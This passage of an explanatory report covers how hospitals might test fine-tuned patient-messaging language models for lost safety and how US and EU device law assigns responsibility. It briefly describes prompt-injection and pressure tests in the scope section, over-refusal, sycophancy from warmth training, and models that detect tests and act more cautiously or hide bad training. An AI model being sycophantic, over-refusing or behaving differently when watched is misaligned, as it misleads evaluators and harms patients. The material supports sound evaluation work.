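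Clinicians should agree on the correct response to each message before they see any replies, and graders shouldn't know which version of the model produced which reply. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA envisages manufacturers fixing the scope, scoring rules, expert graders and pass marks in advance. If these are chosen after the results are known, a hospital that has already paid for the fine-tuning can easily excuse failures.

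### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA's discussion paper proposes ten elements from which a manufacturer would choose according to the device's use and risk. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, lists all ten in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

| Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Speed of escalation as a case develops, false reassurance, too little and too much escalation |
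| S.2 Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Resistance to tricks, pressure and gradual drift; needless refusals |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence, especially where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| E.2 Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, range of diagnoses considered, conclusions reached too early |
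| E.3 Quantitative and measurement analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Plain language, empathy, pressure on patients, excessive trust in the machine |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased messages, long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Differences by population, dialect, accent and literacy |
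| A.1 Agentic competencies | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, asking a person before irreversible steps |

The last element applies only to agentic devices, which carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding and booking an appointment. The other elements apply to the message assistant in its current form.

Innolitics lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour, for the clinical confirmation that would follow the benchmarks. The first and simplest is to run the device on past patients' messages. The second is a shadow deployment, in which the device answers live messages but patients and staff don't see the replies. The other three are conversations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. A hospital could do either of the first two with its own messages.

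### Escalation, scope and uncertainty

Single-message tests only partly measure whether a model escalates urgent cases, because signs of danger often emerge over several messages. A patient might mention a headache, then a fever, then a stiff neck. Testers would count how many messages the model takes to advise emergency care. They would also seek reassurance, writing that this is surely nothing serious, and see whether the model agrees. A hospital that trained its model to sound kinder has particular reason to check this, because training for warmth can make a model more sycophantic.

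A model that sent every patient to the emergency department would get a perfect score on warning-sign messages, so tests also have to count over-escalation as a failure. Hall Render lists the harms as unnecessary care, strain on services, anxious patients and a gradual loss of trust. Patients who have had several needless warnings may ignore a necessary one. The fictional hospital receives 1,800 messages a day without a warning sign, so if the false escalation rate rose from 2% to 5%, the model would send 54 more people a day to urgent care unnecessarily. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an industry group, also asks for risk criteria that cover errors in both directions.

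Scope tests check whether the assistant can be drawn into work that nobody authorised it to do. A tester might say that the clinic is closed and the insulin dose can't wait, or start with an appointment and move gradually to dosing over ten messages. The tester might also use prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in text that the model will read, such as an attached letter. An assistant also fails this element if it refuses permitted requests. For example, an assistant that refuses any message mentioning insulin can't tell a patient which clinic to phone. Such over-refusal is most likely after someone has tried to repair a model's safety. Testers therefore need to match every set of forbidden requests with a set of permitted ones on the same subjects.

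For uncertainty, testers can measure calibration if the model gives a confidence with each answer. They sort N answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average confidenceₖ − share correctₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k. If the model is 90% confident in each of 200 answers and only 150 are right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

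Replies to patients rarely contain percentages, so the test also needs messages that lack a vital fact. For example, a patient might ask whether two medicines are safe together but name only one. The model should ask for the other name or pass the message to a clinician. Testers should then send the message again with both names, because a model that always defers isn't useful.

### The message assistant's results

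The fictional hospital collects 500 warning-sign messages and runs both versions on them. The old version escalates correctly on 490 and the new one on 475.

| | New version correct | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 470 | 20 | 490 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 475 | 25 | 500 |

The McNemar test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 25 messages on which the versions differ. If fine-tuning had made escalation neither better nor worse, each of these messages would be equally likely to favour either version. A split at least as uneven as the observed 20 to 5 would then occur about 0.4% of the time (p = 0.004), so chance is a poor explanation. A quick approximation gives a test statistic of (20 − 5)² / (20 + 5) = 9.0, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

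The estimated loss is (20 − 5) / 500, or 3 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(20 + 5 − (20 − 5)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 1.1 to 4.9 points. With 73,000 warning-sign messages a year, that means roughly 800 to 3,600 more patients who don't get the advice they need. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would widen the interval to between 0.7 and 5.3 points. Pairing also gives the hospital a list of 20 messages to read, which may show what went wrong.

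Before the test, the hospital set a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, the largest drop in escalation it would accept. The new version passes only if the whole interval for that drop lies below 2 points. The upper end of the interval is 4.9, so the new version fails. The rise in task accuracy from 84% to 88% doesn't change the result, because the margin applies only to escalation.

The true loss could still be 1.5 points, which would be within the margin. A non-inferiority rule counts this doubt against the new version, while an ordinary significance test counts it in the version's favour. If the hospital had tried only 50 messages, it would probably have seen about two new failures and perhaps one new pass. That difference would be far from significant, which a careless reader could take as proof that nothing had changed.

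The stricter rule needs more data. Suppose fine-tuning changes the result on 5% of messages but causes as many new passes as new failures, so the model is as safe as before. With 500 messages, it would still fail the 2-point test about half the time. The hospital needs about 980 messages for an 80% chance of passing.

### When a test finds no failures

Some failures, such as telling a suicidal patient how many tablets would be fatal, are too serious to allow a margin of 2 points. The hospital wants to see none at all, but finding none means little unless the test includes a large number of cases.

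If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. With no failures in 300 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

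Suppose two such messages arrive each day, or 730 a year. A rate of 1% would mean about seven dangerous replies a year, and a rate of 0.1% less than one. But the hospital would need about four years to collect 3,000 real messages, so it would have to write most of them or generate them with software. Three hundred rewordings of one message are far less informative than messages from 300 different patients. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should account for differences between synthetic and real data, according to the law firm WSGR in *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

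The rates of rare failures are also hard to compare before and after training. If fine-tuning raised the rate tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%, a test of 300 cases would still find no failures 22% of the time.

### False alarms across 40 hospitals

Suppose all 40 hospitals fine-tune their copies, and the assistant can also book appointments, so all ten elements apply. The manufacturer must then make 400 comparisons. At a 5% error rate, about 20 will show a significant difference even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, about 16 of the 40 hospitals will have at least one false alarm.

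The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It reduces false alarms but also greatly reduces power, the probability of detecting a real loss. The table assumes a true loss of 3 points, 500 messages per test and different results from the original and fine-tuned models on 5% of messages.

| Correction | Threshold for p | Power |
|---|---|---|
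| None | 0.05 | 85% |
| For ten elements | 0.005 | 58% |
| For 400 comparisons | 0.000125 | 20% |

The first hospital's result, p = 0.004, would narrowly count as an alarm after correction for ten elements, but the manufacturer would dismiss it after correction for 400 comparisons. At that stricter threshold, each test would need about 1,300 messages to restore 85% power.

Retesting is usually a better use of effort. When a test gives a p-value below 0.05, the manufacturer repeats it on fresh messages and acts only if the second test confirms the result. This produces, on average, at most one false alarm across the 400 comparisons and detects a real 3-point loss about 73% of the time.

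If a new version must pass a non-inferiority test on every element before release, adding elements makes a safe version more likely to fail, but doesn't make an unsafe version more likely to pass. With an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, an equally safe version would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about 2,000 messages per element. Few hospitals could assemble 20,000 graded test messages alone, which is a strong practical argument for a shared test set.

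### Automated graders

If two versions of a model each answer 500 messages for each of ten elements, they produce 10,000 replies. Clinicians would need about 170 hours to grade them at a minute each, so testers often use another language model instead. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) note in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* that such graders agree well with people on general instruction-following tasks, but question their validity where grading requires expert knowledge.

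Even a fairly accurate grader can make enough errors to hide a real decline in safety. Suppose a grader is wrong about 9% of the hospital's replies, the rate at which the MedHarm judge disagreed with human reviewers, and that its errors are random and go in both directions. About 99 of the 500 messages would then seem to have changed, when only 25 did. The estimated loss would shrink from 3 points to 2.5, and its interval would run from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 6.3, so the decline that clinicians could plainly see would no longer be statistically significant.

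Innolitics has proposed auditing AI graders against an acceptance rate above 95%. With 5% random errors, the interval would still range from a 0.5-point gain to a 5.9-point loss. Innolitics builds grading systems for clients and has argued for them since 2024, which is a reason for some caution about its confidence in them.

A hospital can recover most of the lost accuracy by having clinicians read only the pairs whose two replies got different marks from the grader. In this example, they would read about 200 replies instead of 1,000 and find about 21 of the 25 real changes. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a statistical method for adjusting an AI grader's scores using a small set of human labels. The method should help most when the grader is consistently too lenient or too strict, and less when its mistakes are random.

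Innolitics reports that the FDA would want expert graders to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model. The most convenient grader for a hospital may be a larger model from the same family as the one it fine-tuned, but that grader would not meet this standard and may miss the same warning signs.

### Leaked tests and changing answers

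Public benchmarks are convenient, but models may have seen the questions and answers during training. According to Innolitics, the FDA names this contamination as a weakness of public tests, along with poor resemblance to real use and saturation, when scores are too close to perfect to show differences. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) adds that developers may tune a model to a particular test at the expense of its performance elsewhere.

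Contamination can distort a before-and-after comparison in either direction. If both versions have memorised the safe answers, their scores will hardly differ even if the new one handles unfamiliar messages worse. If fine-tuning erases some of the memorised answers, the score will drop by more than safety did. One solution is to keep the test secret. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's interest in having qualified independent bodies maintain test data and supply expert graders. A hospital's own messages are less likely to have leaked, but the hospital should put all of a patient's messages in either the training set or the test set, because people often write about the same problem twice.

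A language model can also answer the same message differently each time, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If a model escalates a borderline message 80% of the time, two runs of the same model will disagree about that message 32% of the time. The hospital should first run the old version twice and compare the results, to see how many differences appear without fine-tuning. It must also decide in advance how to score repeated runs. A model that handles a message correctly 98% of the time will get it right in all ten of ten runs only 82% of the time, so requiring every run to succeed is much stricter than taking an average.

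Some recent models can detect that a prompt is probably a test, and they may behave more cautiously when they do. A fine-tuned clinical model can also seem safer in testing than it is, even if it does not detect the test. It was fine-tuned on real messages, which are full of typing errors and half-finished thoughts, so a tidy test question may bring out its older, safer behaviour. This fits the evidence that the effects of bad training can stay hidden except on prompts resembling the training data. Testing on real past messages reduces both problems, and a large gap between scores on invented and real messages would itself be a warning.

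### Who sets the margin

The hospital chose the 2-point margin. At 200 warning-sign messages a day, it allows four more patients a day, or 1,460 a year, to miss advice to seek urgent care. The manufacturer and the hospital both have reasons to prefer a wide margin, since a narrow one blocks more updates and costs more to test. Halving the 2-point margin would raise the number of messages needed for an 80% chance of passing from about 980 to about 3,900.

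The FDA has not offered a figure. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency would scale evidence to risk but doesn't say how much scrutiny to expect at each level. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes the more basic objection that pass marks should follow from a product's design requirements, and that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz suggests the FDA should have addressed this before discussing test methods, which seems right because a statistical test can only apply a margin that someone has already justified. The Chamber of Commerce wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the evaluation standards.

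When deciding whether to install an update, it is better to compare the fine-tuned model with the version it would replace than with clinicians, because patients will get one version or the other. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes a different option from the discussion paper, which is to compare the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. A fine-tuned assistant that escalates correctly 95% of the time might beat a median clinician who manages 90% and still be worse than the version it replaces.

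Small accepted losses can also add up. If a hospital retrains its model every year and compares each version only with the last, five true losses of 1.5 points, each within the margin, would lower the escalation rate from 98% to 90.5%. Comparing every version with the authorised one prevents this. Hall Render notes that the FDA's approach could use the assessment made before release as the baseline for later changes. That works for an authorised device if someone keeps the original version and its test results. A hospital that starts from a general-purpose model has no authorised version to compare with, so it must set its own standard for how safe the first version needs to be.

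## When a fine-tuned model is a medical device and who answers for it

Device law requires someone to test a fine-tuned model only if the model is a medical device and someone counts as its manufacturer. Whether it is a device depends mainly on its purpose, and who counts as the manufacturer depends on who changed the model and where they use it.

### Intended use

In US law, software is a device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The FDA can infer the intended use from advertising, the product's design and the way a company distributes it. EU law bases intended use on what the manufacturer writes on the label and in the instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation.

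Under both tests, the same weights can be a device in one product and not in another. Innolitics quotes the FDA's 2026 discussion paper, which states that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". A general-purpose model isn't a device merely because it can describe the symptoms of a blood clot, but a hospital can turn it into one by using it to advise patients, even if the project plan calls it a communication aid. Disclaimers don't help much. Innolitics reports that the FDA would judge an answer by its substance, so an instruction would still count as one even with "talk to your doctor" added.

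Fine-tuning can move a product across this line without anyone intending it. US law excludes software for a hospital's administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, from the definition of a medical device. Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling assistant on old replies, a tenth of which also contain advice about symptoms, and the model learns to give such advice too. The hospital's stated purpose is still administrative, but it chose the training data, and the FDA could treat that choice as evidence of a medical purpose. The hospital's position weakens if its staff notice the advice and leave the assistant running.

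### The US exclusion for decision support

In 2016 Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
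3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The message assistant fails the third criterion because it advises patients. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or carers as a device, and one of its examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

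The hospital could change the workflow so that the model only drafts replies and a nurse approves each one. The user would then be a professional, and a draft about a repeat prescription might meet all four criteria. A draft about chest pain probably wouldn't, because the FDA thinks people making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation and rely more on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. For the same reason, it intends to enforce device rules against software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but not against certain software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk. Escalation is therefore the function most likely to keep the assistant under device law.

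The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives a single answer. The FDA reads the third criterion as covering options for a clinician to consider, so software that gives a specific directive fails it. But the agency will now exercise enforcement discretion where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. Enforcement discretion means the FDA doesn't intend to apply the device rules, but it could change its mind without a new law. A hospital relying on this discretion has weaker protection than one whose software meets all four criteria.

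The fourth criterion is the hardest for a fine-tuned model to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the software, including the data and the study results, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. After a hospital fine-tunes the model, the vendor's description no longer matches it, and the hospital would have to write its own.

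That description would need a good deal of detail. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the labelling gives its purpose, its users and a summary of its performance. The FDA still counts it as a device because clinicians can't tell exactly what information the software used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced a recommendation. Showing which variables mattered would be especially hard with a language model, because it can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

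### Documentation tools

Many hospitals first use language models for documentation, such as turning a recorded consultation into a clinical note. The FDA's 2024 discussion paper listed help with clinical documentation among the administrative uses of generative AI. According to Innolitics, the 2026 paper notes that documentation agents may not be device functions.

The FDA's decision-support guidance is fairly lenient towards tools that draft reports. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the text. It does intend to enforce them if the software analyses the image itself, or if nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources.

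Training a note-writing tool on a hospital's old notes could bring it under device law. Those notes usually end with a diagnosis and a treatment plan, so the model learns to write a plan even when the doctor hasn't mentioned one. The tool is then recommending treatment based on patterns the doctor can't inspect.

NHS England takes a stricter view in its 2025 guidance on note-writing tools. It treats software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation as probably a medical device, but software that only transcribes speech as probably not one. The same tool may therefore need registration as a device in England but not in the United States, even before anyone fine-tunes it.

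### How the EU classifies software

The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion. In 2017 its Court of Justice held that a program checking patients' data for drug interactions and excessive doses was a device, even though it only informed the prescribing doctor. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or looks up information, and software that doesn't serve individual patients. So having a nurse approve every draft would not take the message assistant outside the MDR, though it might take parts of it outside US device law.

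Rule 11 of the MDR sets the risk class by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed blood clot can be fatal, so on a strict reading the message assistant belongs in class III.

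Under the MDR too, general-purpose software such as a language model becomes a device when someone gives it a medical purpose, not merely when a hospital uses it.

### Language-model devices authorised so far

Reports seem to conflict on whether the US FDA has authorised any device enabled by generative AI. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its product, which it called the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. In September, however, MedTech Dive quoted a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, who wrote that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. The same article quotes UpDoc's chief executive praising the FDA's discussion paper.

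The clearance records largely explain the contradiction. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc in December 2025, under the number K253281, as a drug-dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes. It works as follows:

1. A clinician enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing, or by talking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent".
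3. Separate software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.
4. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc showed that its product was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients use with a keypad, and did no clinical testing for the application. Neither the clearance letter nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. The decision summary requires that later changes keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

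In 2024 the FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. If a language model only collects facts for a fixed calculation, the agency may not regard it as integral. Both statements would then be correct: UpDoc's product contains a language model, and the FDA has never authorised a device whose medical advice comes from one. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the records better than a mistake by either side. In June, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raised the possibility that UpDoc was instead announcing a newer clearance not yet in the public database. By August, however, Innolitics was citing K253281 as the clearance of a language-model product.

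The FDA's apparent distinction is open to challenge because the dosing calculator's fixed rules rely on inputs from the model. If the model records a glucose reading of 80 as 180, or doesn't recognise "shaky and sweaty" as a symptom, the rules will produce the wrong instruction. Innolitics also thinks the main risk is that the model will extract or pass on the wrong facts. A customer could therefore make the dosing unsafe by fine-tuning only the conversational part.

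Several other products are close to US authorisation or deliberately outside it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, described most of today's tools as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise a sale, to tools that draft reports on chest X-rays and to one that analyses pathology images. Limbic, which provides therapy by phone with an AI voice, is in a pilot that exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data. The glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that gives wellness recommendations and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

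Europe has gone further. Prof. Valmed, a German assistant for health professionals, uses a language model to answer clinical questions from a library of vetted medical texts. In 2025 its maker announced a class IIb CE marking. So a notified body was willing to certify a product whose main output is text from a language model, at least for professional readers. The certificate wouldn't cover a copy that a hospital had trained further.

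### Manufacturers and remanufacturers in US law

US rules define a manufacturer as anyone who designs, makes, assembles or processes a finished device. This includes a remanufacturer, meaning anyone whose work on a finished device significantly changes its performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. An improvement can count as such a change, even if the person who makes it doesn't sell the result. If the message assistant's specification required it to escalate at least 97% of warning-sign messages, the hospital's version, which escalated 95% in testing, would no longer meet it.

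The FDA wrote its 2024 guidance on remanufacturing mainly for companies that service and repair equipment. The agency considers many software changes likely to be remanufacturing. The changes it lists as probably not remanufacturing include installing the manufacturer's own updates, reinstalling the original software and scanning for viruses. Training a model on 100,000 new examples resembles none of these. The guidance doesn't discuss fine-tuning, but a hospital that fine-tunes an authorised device is therefore probably a remanufacturer if the change is significant.

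The hospital may be exempt from registering with the FDA as a manufacturer, because licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice don't have to register. They don't have to file a 510(k) either, since that duty falls on those who must register. In its policy on medical software, the FDA gives the example of a doctor who builds a heart-recording app for patients. The doctor may let colleagues in the same group practice use it, but becomes a manufacturer by promoting it to doctors in general.

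Lawyers can argue either way about whether this covers a hospital. In the hospital's favour, it acts through licensed clinicians, resembles a large group practice and doesn't sell the model. It could also cite a 2025 judgment by a federal court in Texas, which struck down the FDA's rule on tests that laboratories develop for their own use. The court regarded these tests as professional services rather than devices, and a hospital might describe its own model the same way.

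On the other side, the exemption refers to practitioners, not institutions, and the data scientists who train the model usually have no clinical licence. Since 2000 the FDA has also treated hospitals that reprocess single-use devices as manufacturers. The wording of the exemption supports this stricter view, but the FDA has largely left alone the many hospitals that run prediction models they built themselves.

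Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Hospitals and medical groups have also told the agency that manufacturers should monitor AI devices, according to MedTech Dive. This argument is good when the vendor controls every version, but much weaker when the hospital has trained the model itself, since the vendor may never see the new weights.

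The FDA hasn't settled the matter. Arnold & Porter note that the 2026 discussion paper asks how to divide monitoring duties among manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and others. The agency received hundreds of comments on the paper and still has to develop its policy, as reported by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Modified and in-house devices in the EU

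EU law deals with modification more directly. Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The threshold is low because a possible effect on compliance is enough. Fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour unpredictably, so a hospital could hardly rule out such an effect without testing the device after modifying it. The article exempts adapting a device for an individual patient without changing its purpose, but not adapting it for a whole hospital.

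The hospital would then need technical documentation, a clinical evaluation, a surveillance system and, for a product like the message assistant, a certificate from a notified body. Few hospitals could manage all this for one model.

Article 5(5) offers a lighter route for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The device must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, but it needs no CE marking and no notified body. In return, the hospital must

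- keep the device within its own legal entity;
- make and use it under an appropriate quality management system;
- justify in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance;
- publish a declaration about the device and keep records of its design and performance;
- review experience from clinical use and correct any faults.

Production on an industrial scale doesn't qualify. It is also debatable whether a hospital can use this route for a product it has bought and changed, because Article 5(5) refers to devices "manufactured and used" in the institution. A hospital could argue that fine-tuning creates a new device, while a regulator could reply that Article 16 was written for this case.

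Even if the hospital wins that argument, it has to explain why no equivalent product will do. This is difficult for the hospital in the fictional example, which has just bought one. It complains that the assistant's answers are too long and too general, which an authority may well see as a matter of convenience rather than patients' needs. A hospital whose patients mostly speak a language that the authorised product handles badly would have a much better case. The condition will also become harder to meet as more language-model devices receive CE markings, unless the Commission's proposed revision of the MDR relaxes it.

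Responsibility for compensation is also changing under a new EU product liability law, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The law covers software. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. A patient harmed by a fine-tuned model could then claim against the hospital under this law without proving negligence, but would still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

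### When a hospital becomes a provider under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that fine-tunes an authorised assistant could meet the first condition, and a hospital that turns a general chatbot into a medical adviser could meet the second.

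The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate and supply the information and technical access the new provider needs, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. For AI in medical devices, these rules are among those postponed to August 2028.

In-house devices may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties, because a device that truly meets Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation needs no notified body and so isn't high-risk as a medical device. However, the Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and duties for these apply from December 2027. An assistant that decides which patients to send to the emergency department might well count as one.

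### What contracts can and cannot do

A contract can't transfer the legal status of manufacturer, but it can settle who pays for a failure, who receives information and whether the customer may train the model at all. Developers' standard terms put nearly all the responsibility on the customer. Three examples show how:

- **Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 (2024)** lets customers modify the model but supplies it "as is", and makes them solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. The accompanying policy forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine and requires customers to tell users about known dangers. A hospital that measured a fall in escalation would therefore have something to disclose.
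- **Google's terms for MedGemma**, a family of open medical models released in 2025 for others to adapt, leave customers to obtain any authorisation that clinical use requires. Google also tells them to validate the model for their own purpose, and doesn't intend its raw output to guide diagnosis or treatment directly.
- **OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025** forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A hospital that tuned a hosted OpenAI model and let it answer patients unsupervised could break this rule and lose the service.

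Such terms are also evidence that the developer didn't intend to make a medical device, though advertising the same model for triage would be evidence that it did. Under the AI Act, a clear statement that a system isn't for high-risk use removes the developer's duty to help a customer who uses it that way. The hospital could then have all the duties of a provider without the information it needs to carry them out.

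The contract between a device manufacturer and a hospital can do more for safety than ban fine-tuning. A ban protects the manufacturer in a dispute, but it doesn't help the manufacturer find out whether the hospital has trained its copy of the model on its own machines. Covington notes that the FDA is asking how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect changes in a foundation model. The same methods could help detect changes made by customers. For example, the software could calculate a fingerprint of the model's weights each time it starts and alert the manufacturer if the fingerprint has changed.

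A manufacturer that allows fine-tuning could require notice before training starts, a stored copy of the original weights and a pass on its own safety tests. It should still expect to share responsibility for the result. If it sells a "train on your own letters" button, it has made training part of the product's design and would struggle to deny any responsibility for the tuned versions.

### Responsibility in the four arrangements

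The table shows who would probably count as the manufacturer if the tuned model is a medical device.

| Arrangement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manufacturer tunes its own device for each site | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| (b) Hospital tunes an authorised device | The hospital, as remanufacturer, if the change is significant and no exemption applies | The hospital, under Article 16 or possibly Article 5(5) |
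| (c) Hospital tunes a hosted general-purpose model | The hospital, unless the practitioner exemption applies | The hospital, normally under Article 5(5) |
| (d) Hospital tunes downloaded open weights | The hospital, unless the practitioner exemption applies | The hospital, normally under Article 5(5) |

The law is clearest when the manufacturer does the training. The manufacturer remains responsible even if the hospital supplies bad data, because checking the data is part of designing the device. The law is also fairly clear when a software company fine-tunes someone else's model and sells the result for a medical purpose. That company is the manufacturer in both systems, whatever the model was before.

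When a hospital tunes an authorised device, the main dispute is how much responsibility the original manufacturer keeps. The manufacturer still answers for the version it sold, and its risk analysis must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that installs trainable weights on 40 hospitals' machines can foresee that some hospitals will train the model. It might therefore have to lock the weights or warn customers clearly, but it wouldn't have to test 40 versions it has never seen.

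When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the host could prevent harm by testing every tuned model for lost safety behaviour. Device law generally doesn't require the host to do this, because the host hasn't given the model a medical purpose. When the customer downloads the weights instead, there is no host to do the testing.

The largest gap is in the United States. If a hospital tunes a general-purpose model to draft non-urgent advice for nurses, and the tool meets the four criteria for decision support, it is not a device and so has no manufacturer under device law. If the tool answers patients directly, it is a device, but the hospital may claim the practitioner exemption, and the model's developer can cite its terms of use. In either case, nobody would have a clear duty under device law to check whether fine-tuning had weakened escalation. A patient could still sue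 the hospital for negligence, but only after being harmed.

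## Which changes require a new review

Before releasing a changed device, the manufacturer must decide whether the change needs a new outside review. The legal test is called a revalidation trigger. Manufacturers normally apply it themselves, and a regulator sees their reasoning only if they file an application or an inspector asks for the records.

The fictional hospital's fine-tuning is a hard case because it left the assistant's intended use unchanged and raised the share of acceptable replies from 84% to 88%, but lowered the rate of correct escalation on warning-sign messages from 98% to 95%.

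### The US test for most devices

For devices that reached the market through a 510(k) or De Novo application, the trigger is in a regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3). A manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before making either of two kinds of change:

- one that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device";
- a "major change or modification in the intended use of the device".

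The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. The main exception is a change that fits a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorised. Under the U.S. Code, such a change needs no new 510(k).

The hospital's project doesn't change the intended use on paper. It might in practice if the assistant learned from the training data to adjust insulin doses and the hospital let it keep doing so. Otherwise, whether the project needs a new review depends on the words "could significantly affect", which the FDA interprets in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). This guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers generally follow it.

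The manufacturer starts with its own intentions. If it makes a change in order to improve clinical outcomes significantly or to reduce a known risk, the FDA expects a new 510(k) without further analysis. The hospital wanted shorter and more specific answers, so it could call its aim a matter of style. The manufacturer then works through a flowchart:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect?
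2. Does it only return the device to the specification of the version the FDA last cleared?
3. (a) Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? (b) Does it add or alter a safeguard against serious harm?
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications directly tied to the intended use?

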